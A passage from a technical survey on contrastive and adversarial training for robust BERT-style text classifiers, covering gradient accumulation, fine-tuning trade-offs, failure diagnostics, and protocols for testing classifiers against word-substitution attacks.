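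In SCAT, λ = 1/256 is instead the weight of an extra loss term that matches a text's adversarial copy with one of the text's two random versions. The main loss already matches every pair among these three, and with so small a weight the extra term can hardly affect the result. This value of λ therefore can't be used to decide how to balance a contrastive loss against classification.

CARL delays its contrastive loss for 6,315 steps on short film reviews, 7,200 on Yahoo! Answers, 5,625 on Yelp and 7,750 on AG's News. Qiu and colleagues explain that applying the loss to noisy early representations can make it hard for training to converge. Pan and colleagues apply their contrastive loss from the first step, and their BERT-Large runs on GLUE last only three passes through the data, about as long as CARL's delay. They compute every negative afresh in the current batch, whereas CARL's memory banks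 would keep early, noisy vectors. The delay therefore probably matters more with a memory bank, though neither group compared an early start with a late one.

### Why gradient accumulation adds no negatives

When a batch doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory, the usual remedy is gradient accumulation. The program splits the batch into chunks, runs them one at a time, adds up their gradients and then updates the network once. This works for cross-entropy because each text's loss depends only on that text, so the sum over the chunks equals the loss for the whole batch.

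With InfoNCE, splitting a batch into chunks and adding up their gradients doesn't give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, because every text in the batch appears in the denominator of every other text's loss. A batch of 32 texts gives each anchor 62 negatives. If the program splits it into four chunks of eight, each anchor has only the 14 negatives in its own chunk. The same thing happens when several graphics cards each process part of a batch, unless they exchange their vectors before computing the loss.

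Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, measured the effect on a BERT-based system that retrieves passages to answer questions. They wanted a batch of 128 on a card that could hold eight. With accumulation, a correct passage was among the top five results for 64.3% of questions. Their alternative, GradCache, reached 68.6%. It works in three stages:

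1. Run every chunk through the encoder and keep only the output vectors, not the intermediate results that take up most of the memory.
2. Compute the contrastive loss for the whole batch from those vectors, along with its gradient for each vector.
3. Run each chunk through the encoder again, this time keeping the intermediate results, and use the stored gradients to continue the backward pass into the encoder.

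GradCache computes exactly the full-batch gradient and takes about 20% longer than accumulation. Dropout must switch off the same units in both forward passes over a chunk, or the stored gradients will belong to slightly different vectors. *AFMRL* (2026) uses GradCache to train a model of shop products on text and images. *A Gradient Accumulation Method for Dense Retriever under Memory Constraint* (2024) instead keeps accumulation and adds a memory bank, which can supply more negatives than the full batch would.

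When a program perturbs the whole embedding matrix, the perturbation depends on the gradient summed over the batch. Perturbing the matrix separately for each chunk of the batch therefore also produces different adversarial copies than the full batch would.

More negatives may not be worth the effort for a classifier with few classes, since many of the negatives will share the anchor's label. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned models that match images with text, using adversarial images and a contrastive loss. Batches of 512 and 1,024 improved accuracy on clean images but reduced the gain in robustness, while batches smaller than 256 gave poor results. That minimum doesn't necessarily apply to fine-tuning BERT with cross-entropy, where labels supply much of the training signal. Pan and colleagues improved on plain fine-tuning with batches of 16 and 32.

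### One stage or two

Pan et al. and Qiu et al. train with the classification and contrastive losses at the same time. Meng et al. and Wu & Yeung use the contrastive loss in a separate stage first, then train the classifier.

A separate contrastive stage needs no labels, so it can use text from another dataset. When Meng and colleagues ran this stage on DBpedia's encyclopedia entries and then fine-tuned on AG's News, the Geometry Attack succeeded on 79.2% of the news items that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on 76.9% when the contrastive stage used the news items themselves, and on 86.2% without a contrastive stage. However, the stage takes a lot of computing power. Meng and colleagues used batches of 192 to 1,024 texts on eight graphics cards.

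The other drawback is that fine-tuning can undo what the contrastive stage achieved. Wu and Yeung normally keep SCAT's encoder frozen after that stage, but in an appendix they also fine-tuned the whole network for 50 passes and kept the version that did best on clean validation texts. The results on AG's News, as percentages of 1,000 test texts labelled correctly, were:

| Model | Clean text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack without antonyms |
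|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 95.3 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 41.7 |
| SCAT, then full fine-tuning | 95.4 | 21.5 | 9.7 | 33.7 |
| SCAT, encoder frozen | 91.7 | 43.8 | 31.5 | 57.9 |

Full fine-tuning recovered all the clean accuracy but lost most of the protection against TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack, the fine-tuned model was easier to fool than plain BERT, which had never gone through the contrastive stage. Unfiltered BERT-Attack may replace a word with its antonym, which can change a text's meaning, but the fine-tuned model was also easier to fool than plain BERT when the attack excluded antonyms.

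The loss of accuracy under attack was smaller on DBpedia. Accuracy after TextFooler was 48.5% with the encoder frozen, 36.7% after full fine-tuning and 20.1% for plain BERT. Full fine-tuning also beat plain BERT under both forms of BERT-Attack. These comparisons use a single training run of SCAT, but the differences on both datasets are mostly too large to come from the choice of test texts.

Even a short run of ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave only modest protection, so the unusual length of SCAT's 50-pass run may not explain the loss of protection. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned on AG's News for only two passes at the same learning rate. Their figures imply an accuracy of about 18% after TextFooler, compared with 12% without the contrastive stage. That six-point gain is close to the five points that SCAT kept after 50 passes, though the two contrastive stages differ in many ways.

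Joint training avoids this problem because the contrastive loss stays active until the end. It is the simpler choice for a user who has labels and mainly wants better accuracy on ordinary text, although it needs labels throughout and the two losses can conflict. A separate stage makes more sense when there is plenty of unlabelled text, or when the user will give up a few points of clean accuracy for robustness and can keep the encoder frozen. None of the four groups tested both approaches with the same encoder and data.

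### Keeping robustness through fine-tuning

The same problem appeared earlier in work on images. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the mismatch between the contrastive task and the later classification task. They left ordinary full fine-tuning out of their experiments because they said it can't preserve robustness. SCAT's results on DBpedia show that this claim is too strong for text, although it nearly holds on AG's News.

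Fan and colleagues compared three ways of adding a classifier to an encoder trained for robustness. The accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, in per cent, was:

| How the encoder was trained | Encoder frozen, classifier trained on clean images | Encoder frozen, classifier trained on adversarial images | Whole network trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 44.4 | 46.8 | 49.9 |
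| Kim and colleagues' contrastive method | 39.5 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| AdvCL, the method of Fan and colleagues | 50.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The gap between the two contrastive methods shrinks from 11 points to 1.4 once the whole network trains on adversarial images. So the quality of the contrastive stage matters most when little training follows it. The pattern is similar for text. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the contrastive stage lowered the Geometry Attack's success rate on AG's News by about ten points when ordinary fine-tuning followed, but by only two when adversarial training followed.

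AdvCL reduces the mismatch by grouping the unlabelled images into clusters and training the encoder to also predict each image's cluster. This raised accuracy on attacked images from 48.9% to 50.5%, and on clean images from 77.7% to 80.9%. Wu and Yeung tried a remedy that matches the middle column of the table. They kept SCAT's encoder frozen and added texts altered by TextFooler to the classifier's training set, which raised accuracy under TextFooler attack from 43.8% to 50.0%. Part of this gain may not carry over to other attacks, because TextFooler was used for both training and testing.

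Adversarial fine-tuning can also damage an encoder. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, found that it moves the parameters further from their pretrained values the more weight it gives to robustness. They argue that the network forgets general features of language that would have helped it resist attacks. Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder and adds a contrastive loss:

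$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f(\hat{s}_i, t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(f(\hat{s}_i, t_j))}$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the trained encoder's vector for the adversarial copy of text $i$, and $t_i$ is the frozen encoder's vector for the clean text. The function $f$ passes its two input vectors through small projection networks, takes the cosine similarity of the results, and divides it by a temperature of 0.2. The sum covers $t_i$ and the vectors of other texts with the same label.

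RIFT therefore uses only same-class negatives, the ones that CARL leaves out. The classification loss already pushes apart texts of different classes, and Dong and colleagues want the contrastive loss to preserve the differences within a class. When they drew negatives from all classes instead, accuracy under attack fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points across two datasets, two encoders and two attacks. RIFT raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 74.8% to 77.2% under one word-substitution attack and from 68.3% to 70.1% under another. Penalising changes in the model's parameters didn't help consistently.

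RIFT ties the network to the ordinary pretrained encoder, but after a contrastive stage it would be more natural to tie it to the encoder that stage produced. *BIRD* (2025) describes a related technique from earlier work on robustness, which penalises the next-to-last layer's features for drifting from those of a robust model. It also describes training the new classifier on a frozen encoder first, then fine-tuning everything. Either method could be tried on SCAT, for which Wu and Yeung leave open how to improve fine-tuning.

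Other methods change fewer parameters. *ROSE* (2022) fine-tunes language models but filters out parameter updates classified as unreliable. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that adjusting the middle of the network, such as its attention layers, balances accuracy and robustness better than full fine-tuning or training only the classifier. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a separate network to process the input before it reaches the model.

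### Failures and how they show

**The perturbation is too small.** With dropout off, the cross-entropy on the perturbed copies is then almost the same as on the clean texts. The contrastive loss may still look normal during training, because dropout makes the two vectors of a pair differ even if the perturbation does nothing. Rounding can also cause this failure. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 1/32 and 1/16 are about 0.00024 apart. If the embedding matrix uses that format, adding the smallest ε in the grid, 0.0001, leaves every entry in that range unchanged.

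**The perturbation is too large.** The loss on the adversarial copies stays high throughout training, and clean accuracy often drops. With word substitutions, reading a few dozen copies shows whether their labels still fit. People can't read perturbed embeddings, but a program can find the word nearest to each perturbed vector and count how many words have changed. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to turn perturbed vectors back into words. In one film review, "intermittent" pleasures became "occasional" ones, which keeps the meaning. In another, a film that plays "equally well" on two kinds of screen became one that plays "more well" on all of them, which changes the meaning slightly.

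**The contrastive loss is near zero from the start.** The matching task is too easy, and the method reduces to adversarial training. The loss value alone can mislead because it depends heavily on temperature. The margin by which each text is closer to its copy than to its nearest negative is more informative. If that margin is wide for every text in the first few batches, the copies need to be harder to match or the negatives closer. Restoring the embedding matrix before the perturbed pass instead of after it causes the same symptom.

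**The representations collapse.** If every text gets the same vector, the network can't distinguish the positive from the negatives, and with 62 negatives the loss stays at 4.14. Incorrectly matched pairs can also keep the loss near that value, so the average similarity between different texts is a useful second check. It should be measured on both *h* and *z*, because the classifier takes *h* as input.

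A short distance between texts and their attacked copies does not rule out a milder contraction, in which different texts also move somewhat closer together. On Yelp reviews, Meng and colleagues found that adversarial training without a contrastive stage cut the average distance between a text and its attacked copy from 3.5 to 0.7, but also cut the distance between different texts from 3.7 to 3.2. With the contrastive stage, the distances were 0.5 and 3.4. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96% in both cases, so the contraction did little harm here.

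**Clean accuracy falls as λ rises.** This suggests that the contrastive loss is pushing apart texts with the same label. Comparing accuracy on clean validation texts at several values of λ, including zero, will reveal the drop. A small drop may be due to chance. On CoLA, RoBERTa-Large scored 69.9 without the contrastive loss and 69.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between random seeds.

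The contrastive loss can also be weighted too heavily without lowering clean accuracy. When Dong and colleagues raised its weight in RIFT from 0.7 to 1.0 on SNLI, clean accuracy rose from 80.4% to 80.6%, but accuracy under one attack fell from 74.3% to 73.2%. Accuracy under attack is therefore a better guide for choosing the weight when the goal is robustness.

**The model learns one synonym list.** Wu and Yeung ran contrastive training without adversarial copies, making the two versions of each text either with random words or with synonyms chosen in the same way as TextFooler's. The accuracy of BERT on AG's News, in per cent, was:

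| Replacement words in training | Clean text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack without antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.4 | 37.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Synonyms | 89.4 | 63.4 | 18.6 | 30.2 |

The synonym model seems by far the best defence when tested only against TextFooler. But it did worse than plain BERT against BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model instead of a synonym list. You can catch this failure by testing with an attack whose replacement words come from a different source than those used in training.

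An attack's success rate can be low even when training has failed. TextFooler flipped only 26% of the correct labels from a network trained from scratch on the synonym versions, compared with 29% for the BERT trained on synonyms and 60% for the BERT trained on random words. But the network trained from scratch labelled just 34.0% of clean texts correctly and 25.3% after the attack, and guessing among the four classes would get 25%.

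**Robustness declines late in training.** *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* reports that robustness rises with accuracy early in fine-tuning, then peaks and declines. Clean validation accuracy does not show this decline. Dong and colleagues stop training when accuracy under attack is highest. At the speeds Meng and colleagues measured, attacking 500 AG's News texts takes about four minutes with the Geometry Attack and 21 with TextFooler, so checking robustness after each pass through the data is practical. The final test should use a different attack from the one used to choose the stopping point.

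## Testing a trained classifier under attack

A robustness test runs an attack on the finished classifier and counts the texts that still get the right label. The count depends on the attack's settings as well as on the classifier, so every model in a comparison must face the same texts, attacks and limits. A workable protocol has six steps:

1. Draw 1,000 texts at random from a test set that played no part in training or in the choice of settings.
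2. Train every model from at least three random seeds. For comparison, include the same encoder after ordinary fine-tuning and after adversarial training without a contrastive loss.
3. Choose at least two attacks, one of which takes its replacement words from a source that training did not use. Fix the attacks' limits in advance.
4. Run each attack separately on each model, once as the model stands and once after adjusting its confidence on clean validation texts. Keep the lower accuracy.
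5. Report clean accuracy and after-attack accuracy for every seed.
6. Ask people to label a sample of the texts that fooled the classifier, mixed with unaltered ones.

### Four standard attacks

Most researchers now run published attacks from a shared toolkit. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a Python package of the same name with 16 built-in attacks. Each attack has four parts: a goal function that defines success, usually any wrong label; a transformation that generates possible changes to the text; constraints that rule some of them out; and a search method that selects which to try next.

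The four word-substitution attacks that appear most often differ mainly in where their replacement words come from:

| Attack | Source of replacement words |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors |
| PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) | Synonyms in WordNet |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for a hidden word |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses with the original word left in place |

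All four rank the words of a text by their influence on the classifier, then replace them one at a time until the label flips. In Jin and colleagues' description of TextFooler, a replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole text must stay similar enough to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. If any allowed replacements flip the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the text most similar. If none do, it keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right label and moves on to the next word. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 357 queries per text on AG's News and 1,134 on IMDB.

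### Limits on what the attack may change

Papers can run the same attack with different settings. Jin and colleagues' paper gives TextFooler a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while Wu and Yeung used 0.5, following the attack's published instructions. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed common limits for comparing defences. These require a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 and allow at most 50 candidate replacements per word. An attack may change up to 30% of the words in AG's News and 10% in IMDB, where the texts are much longer. The number of queries is limited to 50 times the number of words.

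Plain BERT's accuracy on AG's News after TextFooler is 12.5% in Jin and colleagues' paper, 16.6% in Wu and Yeung's and 19.1% in Li and colleagues'. Each group also trained its own classifier, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. A defence can therefore appear to gain several points if its baseline comes from another group's paper.

Stricter limits can nearly disarm an attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people how similar words and sentences had to be before readers agreed that the meaning was unchanged. They then raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity to 0.9 and its minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT on short film reviews was:

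| Version of TextFooler | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original limits | 86.6 |
| All strict limits | 10.6 |
| Strict, without the grammar checker | 11.6 |
| Strict, without the sentence limit | 28.7 |
| Strict, without the word limit | 52.9 |

The strict limits exclude some texts that are plainly not fair tests. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's switch from positive to negative is hard to call an error. But a cosine threshold also blocks harmless substitutions, and an attacker doesn't have to respect it. Running both versions of the attack gives a better picture than running either alone, because the 10.6% success rate under the strict limits doesn't prove that BERT is safe, and the 86.6% rate under the looser ones probably overstates how fragile it is.

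Results for attacks that use BERT's guesses should state whether antonyms were excluded and how many candidates were tried. In Wu and Yeung's tests, excluding antonyms roughly doubled plain BERT's accuracy after BERT-Attack. TextAttack's documentation describes its version of BERT-Attack as very slow and suggests trying fewer candidates, but this would also make the attack weaker.

### Converting between the metrics

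Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test texts correctly and an attack flips 705 of those. The attack leaves the 60 misclassified texts alone, since they are already wrong. Clean accuracy is 94%. The attack success rate is 705/940, or 75%. The classifier still labels 235 texts correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 23.5%. In general,

$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

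Wu and Yeung also report an attack failure rate, which is 1 minus the success rate and would be 25% here.

The success rate ignores clean accuracy. If another classifier labels 880 texts correctly and the attack flips 660, the success rate is again 75%, but only 22% of the texts end up with the right label. After-attack accuracy reflects both errors on clean text and errors caused by the attack, so it's the better single figure for choosing a classifier. The success rate is useful for checking whether a defence has made correct labels harder to flip.

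The success rate's denominator needs checking in each paper. Meng and colleagues first define the rate over all test examples, which would make it 70.5% in the example above, but in describing their experiments they define it over correctly classified examples only. The conversion also requires clean accuracy and success rate to be measured on the same texts. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attacks on 1,000 texts. For plain BERT on AG's News, the formula gives an accuracy under attack of 19.3% from their clean accuracy of 94.5% and success rate of 79.6%, slightly above the 19.1% they report.

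Two further measures describe the attacker's effort. Li and colleagues count the attack's queries to the classifier, and Meng and colleagues report the share of words the attack replaced. Higher numbers suggest a more robust classifier, but neither number measures how many predictions the attack changed.

### Sampling error and seeds

The 1,000 texts are a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different result. If *p* is the after-attack accuracy and *n* the number of texts, the standard error is

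$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.235 \times 0.765}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 2.6 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,900 texts. Attacking that many would take nearly five hours per model at the speed Meng and colleagues measured for TextFooler on AG's News.

Testing both models on the same texts makes a comparison more precise without extra work. Suppose a second classifier still labels 265 of 1,000 texts correctly under attack, three percentage points more than the first. If the two were tested on different samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.8 points, and chance could explain the gap. If they were tested on the same texts, and only the second was correct under attack on 80 of them and only the first on 50, the margin would be about 2.2 points, so the gap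 would probably be real for these two trained models.

A result measured under attack might not hold if someone trained the models again, because fine-tuning depends on batch order, dropout and any randomly initialised weights. Wu and Yeung trained SCAT on DBpedia three times from random initial weights. Accuracy after BERT-Attack without antonyms was 49.4%, 36.4% and 51.4%, a range of 15 points, although the sampling margin for each run is only about three points. The same method starting from pretrained BERT gave 75.1%, 74.1% and 73.8%. Testing on more texts would not reduce the variation between training runs, and only more runs can measure it.

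### Attacking each model afresh

It takes less computation to attack the ordinary classifier once, save the altered texts and test every defended model on them. Meng and colleagues object that these saved texts are easier to resist than a live attack. Part of the explanation is that the search stops as soon as the prediction flips, so an altered text may lie only just beyond the ordinary classifier's decision boundary. Any retraining shifts the boundary a little, which can put the text back on the correct side even if the new classifier is no more robust.

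Testing a classifier on texts saved from an attack on another model can greatly overstate its robustness. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers of short film reviews built on DeBERTa, a later encoder of BERT's type, including one trained with an adversarial method called DDi-AT. That classifier was 52.5% accurate on texts that TextFooler had made against an ordinary classifier. Under a properly adjusted attack on the classifier itself, its accuracy was 18.4%, close to the ordinary classifier's 17.8%. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was 87.9%, so the saved texts caused only about half the drop in accuracy that the direct attack did.

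Testing a classifier on perturbed embeddings can't replace a live attack with real words either. Li and colleagues trained BERT against embedding-space perturbations with a size limit of 0.01, a common choice. Its accuracy on AG's News under the TextFooler attack was 21.8%, compared with 19.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, a gap that sampling error could explain. Raising the limit to 0.1 increased accuracy under attack to 43.6%. Training on perturbed embeddings can thus help against real substitutions, but how much it helps depends on the size of the perturbations.

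### An attack that training has not seen

A defence can also look strong because it has learned the attacker's word list, as happened with the BERT that Wu and Yeung trained on synonyms. Li and colleagues measured this advantage directly for three defences that need a synonym list. They trained each one with the attacker's list and again with a list from different word vectors. The accuracy on AG's News after TextFooler, in per cent, was:

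| Defence | Attacker's list | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

Sharing the list added 11 to 16 points. Even the "different" list was not fully independent. For words in both lists, 73% of the defender's synonyms were also in the attacker's list.

The best outside attack for testing a contrastive method depends on how that method makes its copies. The Geometry Attack takes candidates from BERT, as BAE and BERT-Attack do, and filters them with the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses. PWWS relies on WordNet instead, so it is more independent than those three for testing a model trained on the Geometry Attack's copies, but it would be a poor choice for CLINE, whose training also uses WordNet. If the classifier will face deliberate misspellings, the test should include an attack that changes letters, such as DeepWordBug,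 because BAE, BERT-Attack, TextFooler and PWWS do not.

### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

TextFooler chooses word substitutions by how much they lower the classifier's confidence. If the confidence barely changes, TextFooler has little to guide its search and may miss adversarial examples that a better search would find.

Suppose a classifier scores the right label for a review 4 points above the wrong one, which gives a confidence of 0.982. Deleting one word cuts the lead to 3 and the confidence to 0.953. Deleting a different word instead cuts them only to 3.9 and 0.980, so the attack starts with the word whose deletion lowers confidence more. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the leads become 400, 300 and 390, and in ordinary computer arithmetic the confidence rounds to exactly 1 in all three cases. The two words then tie, although the classifier still gives every text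 the same label as before.

Raina and colleagues did much the same to a trained classifier. The overconfident copy made the same predictions as the original, so it was no more stable, but it scored far better under attack. Its accuracy was 54.4% after TextFooler, compared with 17.8% for the original, and 59.3% after PWWS, compared with 20.4%. The difference was smaller after BAE, where the copy scored 37.7% and the original 31.4%. TextFooler's ranking of the words for the copy had a correlation of only 0.29 with its ranking for the original, where 1 would mean the same order. With two classes, multiplying the scores can't change this order in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably changed it.

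The remedy is to restore ordinary confidence before the attack by dividing the classifier's scores by a temperature *T* before the softmax. This *T* is separate from the τ in the contrastive loss. The tester chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on clean, labelled validation texts, attacks the adjusted classifier, and then tries the resulting texts on the original one. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so every text that fools the adjusted classifier also fools the original. This adjustment lowered the overconfident copy's accuracy after TextFooler from 54.4% to 17.8%, the same as the ordinary classifier's.

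Extremely low confidence can also disrupt an attack. On AG's News, shrinking the scores raised accuracy after TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%. Fitting the temperature *T* to clean texts did not correct an underconfident classifier of film reviews, so Raina and colleagues searched for the *T* that made an attack on validation texts most successful. This worked, but it takes longer because it repeats the attack at many temperatures.

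Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues traced DDi-AT's apparent robustness to a step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every update. Adding this step to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 47.2%, and adjusting the temperature brought it back to 18.8%. FreeLB without the step scored 19.5% both before and after the adjustment, so adversarial training doesn't always cause overconfidence.

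Raina and colleagues did not test contrastive methods, which they name as a subject for future work. The contrastive loss doesn't involve the output layer, and when it uses cosine similarity it ignores the length of the vectors, so minimizing it should not directly inflate the scores. CARL is more likely to inflate them, because longer vectors can lower its loss as printed. Those same vectors go into the output layer, so doubling the length of *h* doubles every score.

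Contrastive training may also reduce the attack's signal by making the classifier really more stable. If *h* barely moves when a word changes, the confidence barely moves either. Adjusting the temperature doesn't change *h*, so this kind of robustness should survive the test. The main contrastive defences date from 2021 to 2023, before Raina and colleagues published the test, so their results need to be checked with it.

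Two other signs can reveal that an attack's search was misled. The first is unusually high average confidence on both clean and attacked texts. The ordinary film-review classifier averaged 97.1% on clean texts and 86.0% on attacked ones, while the overconfident copy stayed above 99.9% on both. The second is a model losing more accuracy to saved texts made against another model than to an attack run directly on it, since the direct attack should normally do more damage. PWWS texts made against the ordinary classifier left DDi-AT with 50.0% accuracy, but PWWS aimed directly at DDi-AT left it with 61.1%.

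Voting can hide the signal in a similar way, because a single word swap rarely changes enough votes to guide the attack's search. SAFER classifies many randomly altered versions of a text and combines the results. Li and colleagues found that its accuracy on AG's News after TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. They recommend averaging the scores when testing a new defence.

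### Whether people still agree with the label

Every metric so far assumes that an altered text keeps its original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, checked this with 378 participants, who judged original reviews and reviews that had fooled a sentiment classifier. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the attacked texts. The figures for the four standard attacks were:

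| Attack | Expected label (%) |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 |
| BAE | 55.4 |

Guessing between two labels would be right 50% of the time, so readers could learn little about the original opinion from BAE's texts. TextFooler's result did not differ significantly from the result for unaltered reviews. But in the study by Morris and colleagues, people gave TextFooler's texts an average of only 3.28 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, where 4 meant they agreed that it was preserved. The two findings are compatible, because a review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly favourable.

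The share of invalid attacks can be roughly estimated from these figures, assuming that each altered review either keeps or reverses its opinion and that readers misjudge 11.2% of reviews in both cases, as they did with the originals. About 4% of TextFooler's successful texts would then have changed their true label, compared with 23% for BERT-Attack and 43% for BAE. The share of invalid attacks would be larger if many texts became ambiguous instead of reversing. The rates could be quite different for news topics, which Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test.

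If BAE had produced the 705 flips in the earlier example, and 43% of them were invalid, about 402 would be real errors. Counting the other 303 texts as correctly classified would raise after-attack accuracy from 23.5% to 53.8%. That figure is an upper limit, because the search stopped at each invalid text and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

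## Reported accuracy on clean text

Pan and colleagues designed their method for ordinary text and report the fullest results on it. They fine-tuned BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large in the ordinary way, then repeated the training with adversarial copies and the contrastive loss. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2022, they report "consistent improvement", and the score rose in all 20 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. It is less certain how large the gains are and how much of them comes from the contrastive loss.

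### Seven GLUE tasks

In this table, "plain" means ordinary fine-tuning, "adversarial" means adversarial training without the contrastive loss, and "full" means both together.

| Task | Training texts | BERT plain | BERT full | RoBERTa plain | RoBERTa adversarial | RoBERTa full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 393,000 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
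| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 105,000 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| SST-2: is a film review favourable? | 67,000 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| RTE: does one passage imply another? | 2,500 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
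| Average | | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.4 |

Five of the scores are accuracy in per cent. The CoLA score is the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect labels. The MRPC score is F1, which combines the share of true paraphrases the model finds with the share of its predicted paraphrases that are correct.

BERT-Large gained 1.7 points on average, a third of it from CoLA, and RoBERTa-Large gained 1.3. The size of the gain depends partly on the baseline. On QQP, RoBERTa's developers had reported 92.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, but Pan and colleagues got 91.8 in their own run. Measured against the published figure, the gain on QQP is 0.3 points instead of 0.7.

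BERT-Large's gains on MRPC and RTE were not statistically significant, nor were RoBERTa-Large's on RTE and CoLA. RoBERTa-Large's gain on MRPC is marked as significant in the paper's results table but listed as not significant in the text. The table also does not mark RoBERTa-Large's gain on SST-2 as significant. RTE's development set has only 277 pairs of passages, so the gains there amount to six more correct pairs for BERT-Large and four for RoBERTa-Large.

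### Recognising what a user wants

Pan and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-Large on intent classification, in which a chatbot has to work out what a user is asking for. CLINC covers ten areas such as work and travel, BANKING contains customer queries to a bank, and HWU contains commands to a home assistant. They scored each model on the full test set and on a difficult subset, which holds the queries whose wording is least like that of the training queries with the same intent. Accuracy in per cent was:

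| Dataset | Intents | Full set, plain | Full set, full method | Difficult, plain | Difficult, adversarial | Difficult, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 150 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.1 |
| BANKING | 77 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| HWU | 64 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 |
| Average | | 94.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 90.1 |

Pan and colleagues report that all six gains over plain fine-tuning are significant under McNemar's test, which considers only the texts that exactly one of the two models labelled correctly. The gain on BANKING's difficult subset is 27 queries, but the gains on CLINC's and HWU's are only eight each. For a net gain of eight to be significant at the 5% level, the new model can have mislabelled at most two to four queries that the old one got right, depending on the version of the test. Such close agreement is unusual for two separately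 trained models that each get about 60 queries wrong, so those two results call for some caution.

In another experiment, they trained the full method on half of each intent's examples. It averaged 94.5% on the full test sets, 1.1 points below its score with all the data and only 0.1 points below plain fine-tuning with all the data. They conclude that the method makes better use of each example, but they don't report how plain fine-tuning does with half the data. If it also lost 1.1 points, it would score 93.5%, and the method's advantage would still be one point. Half the data is still 60 to 78 examples per intent on average, and chatbot developers may have far fewer.

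### What the contrastive loss adds

The gains so far come from adversarial training and the contrastive loss together. Training without the contrastive loss shows how much each contributes. For RoBERTa-Large on GLUE, adversarial training alone raised the average by 0.8 points, and the contrastive loss added another 0.5. On the difficult intent queries, adversarial training added 0.7 points and the contrastive loss added 1.3.

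The GLUE figure depends heavily on one small task, RTE. Adding the contrastive loss raised the RTE score by 1.8 points, or five more pairs of passages classified correctly, which is more than half of the total gain over the seven tasks. The average gain on the other six is 0.25 points, including a loss of 0.5 on CoLA.

The contrastive gains on the intent datasets are more even, at 1.3 points on CLINC, 1.5 on BANKING and 1.0 on HWU. The overall gain from adversarial training on the difficult queries, however, came entirely from BANKING, because a small loss on CLINC cancelled a small gain on HWU. The intent results are better evidence for the contrastive loss than the GLUE average is, although the three gains total only about 27 of 2,140 queries.

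### Is it the number of classes?

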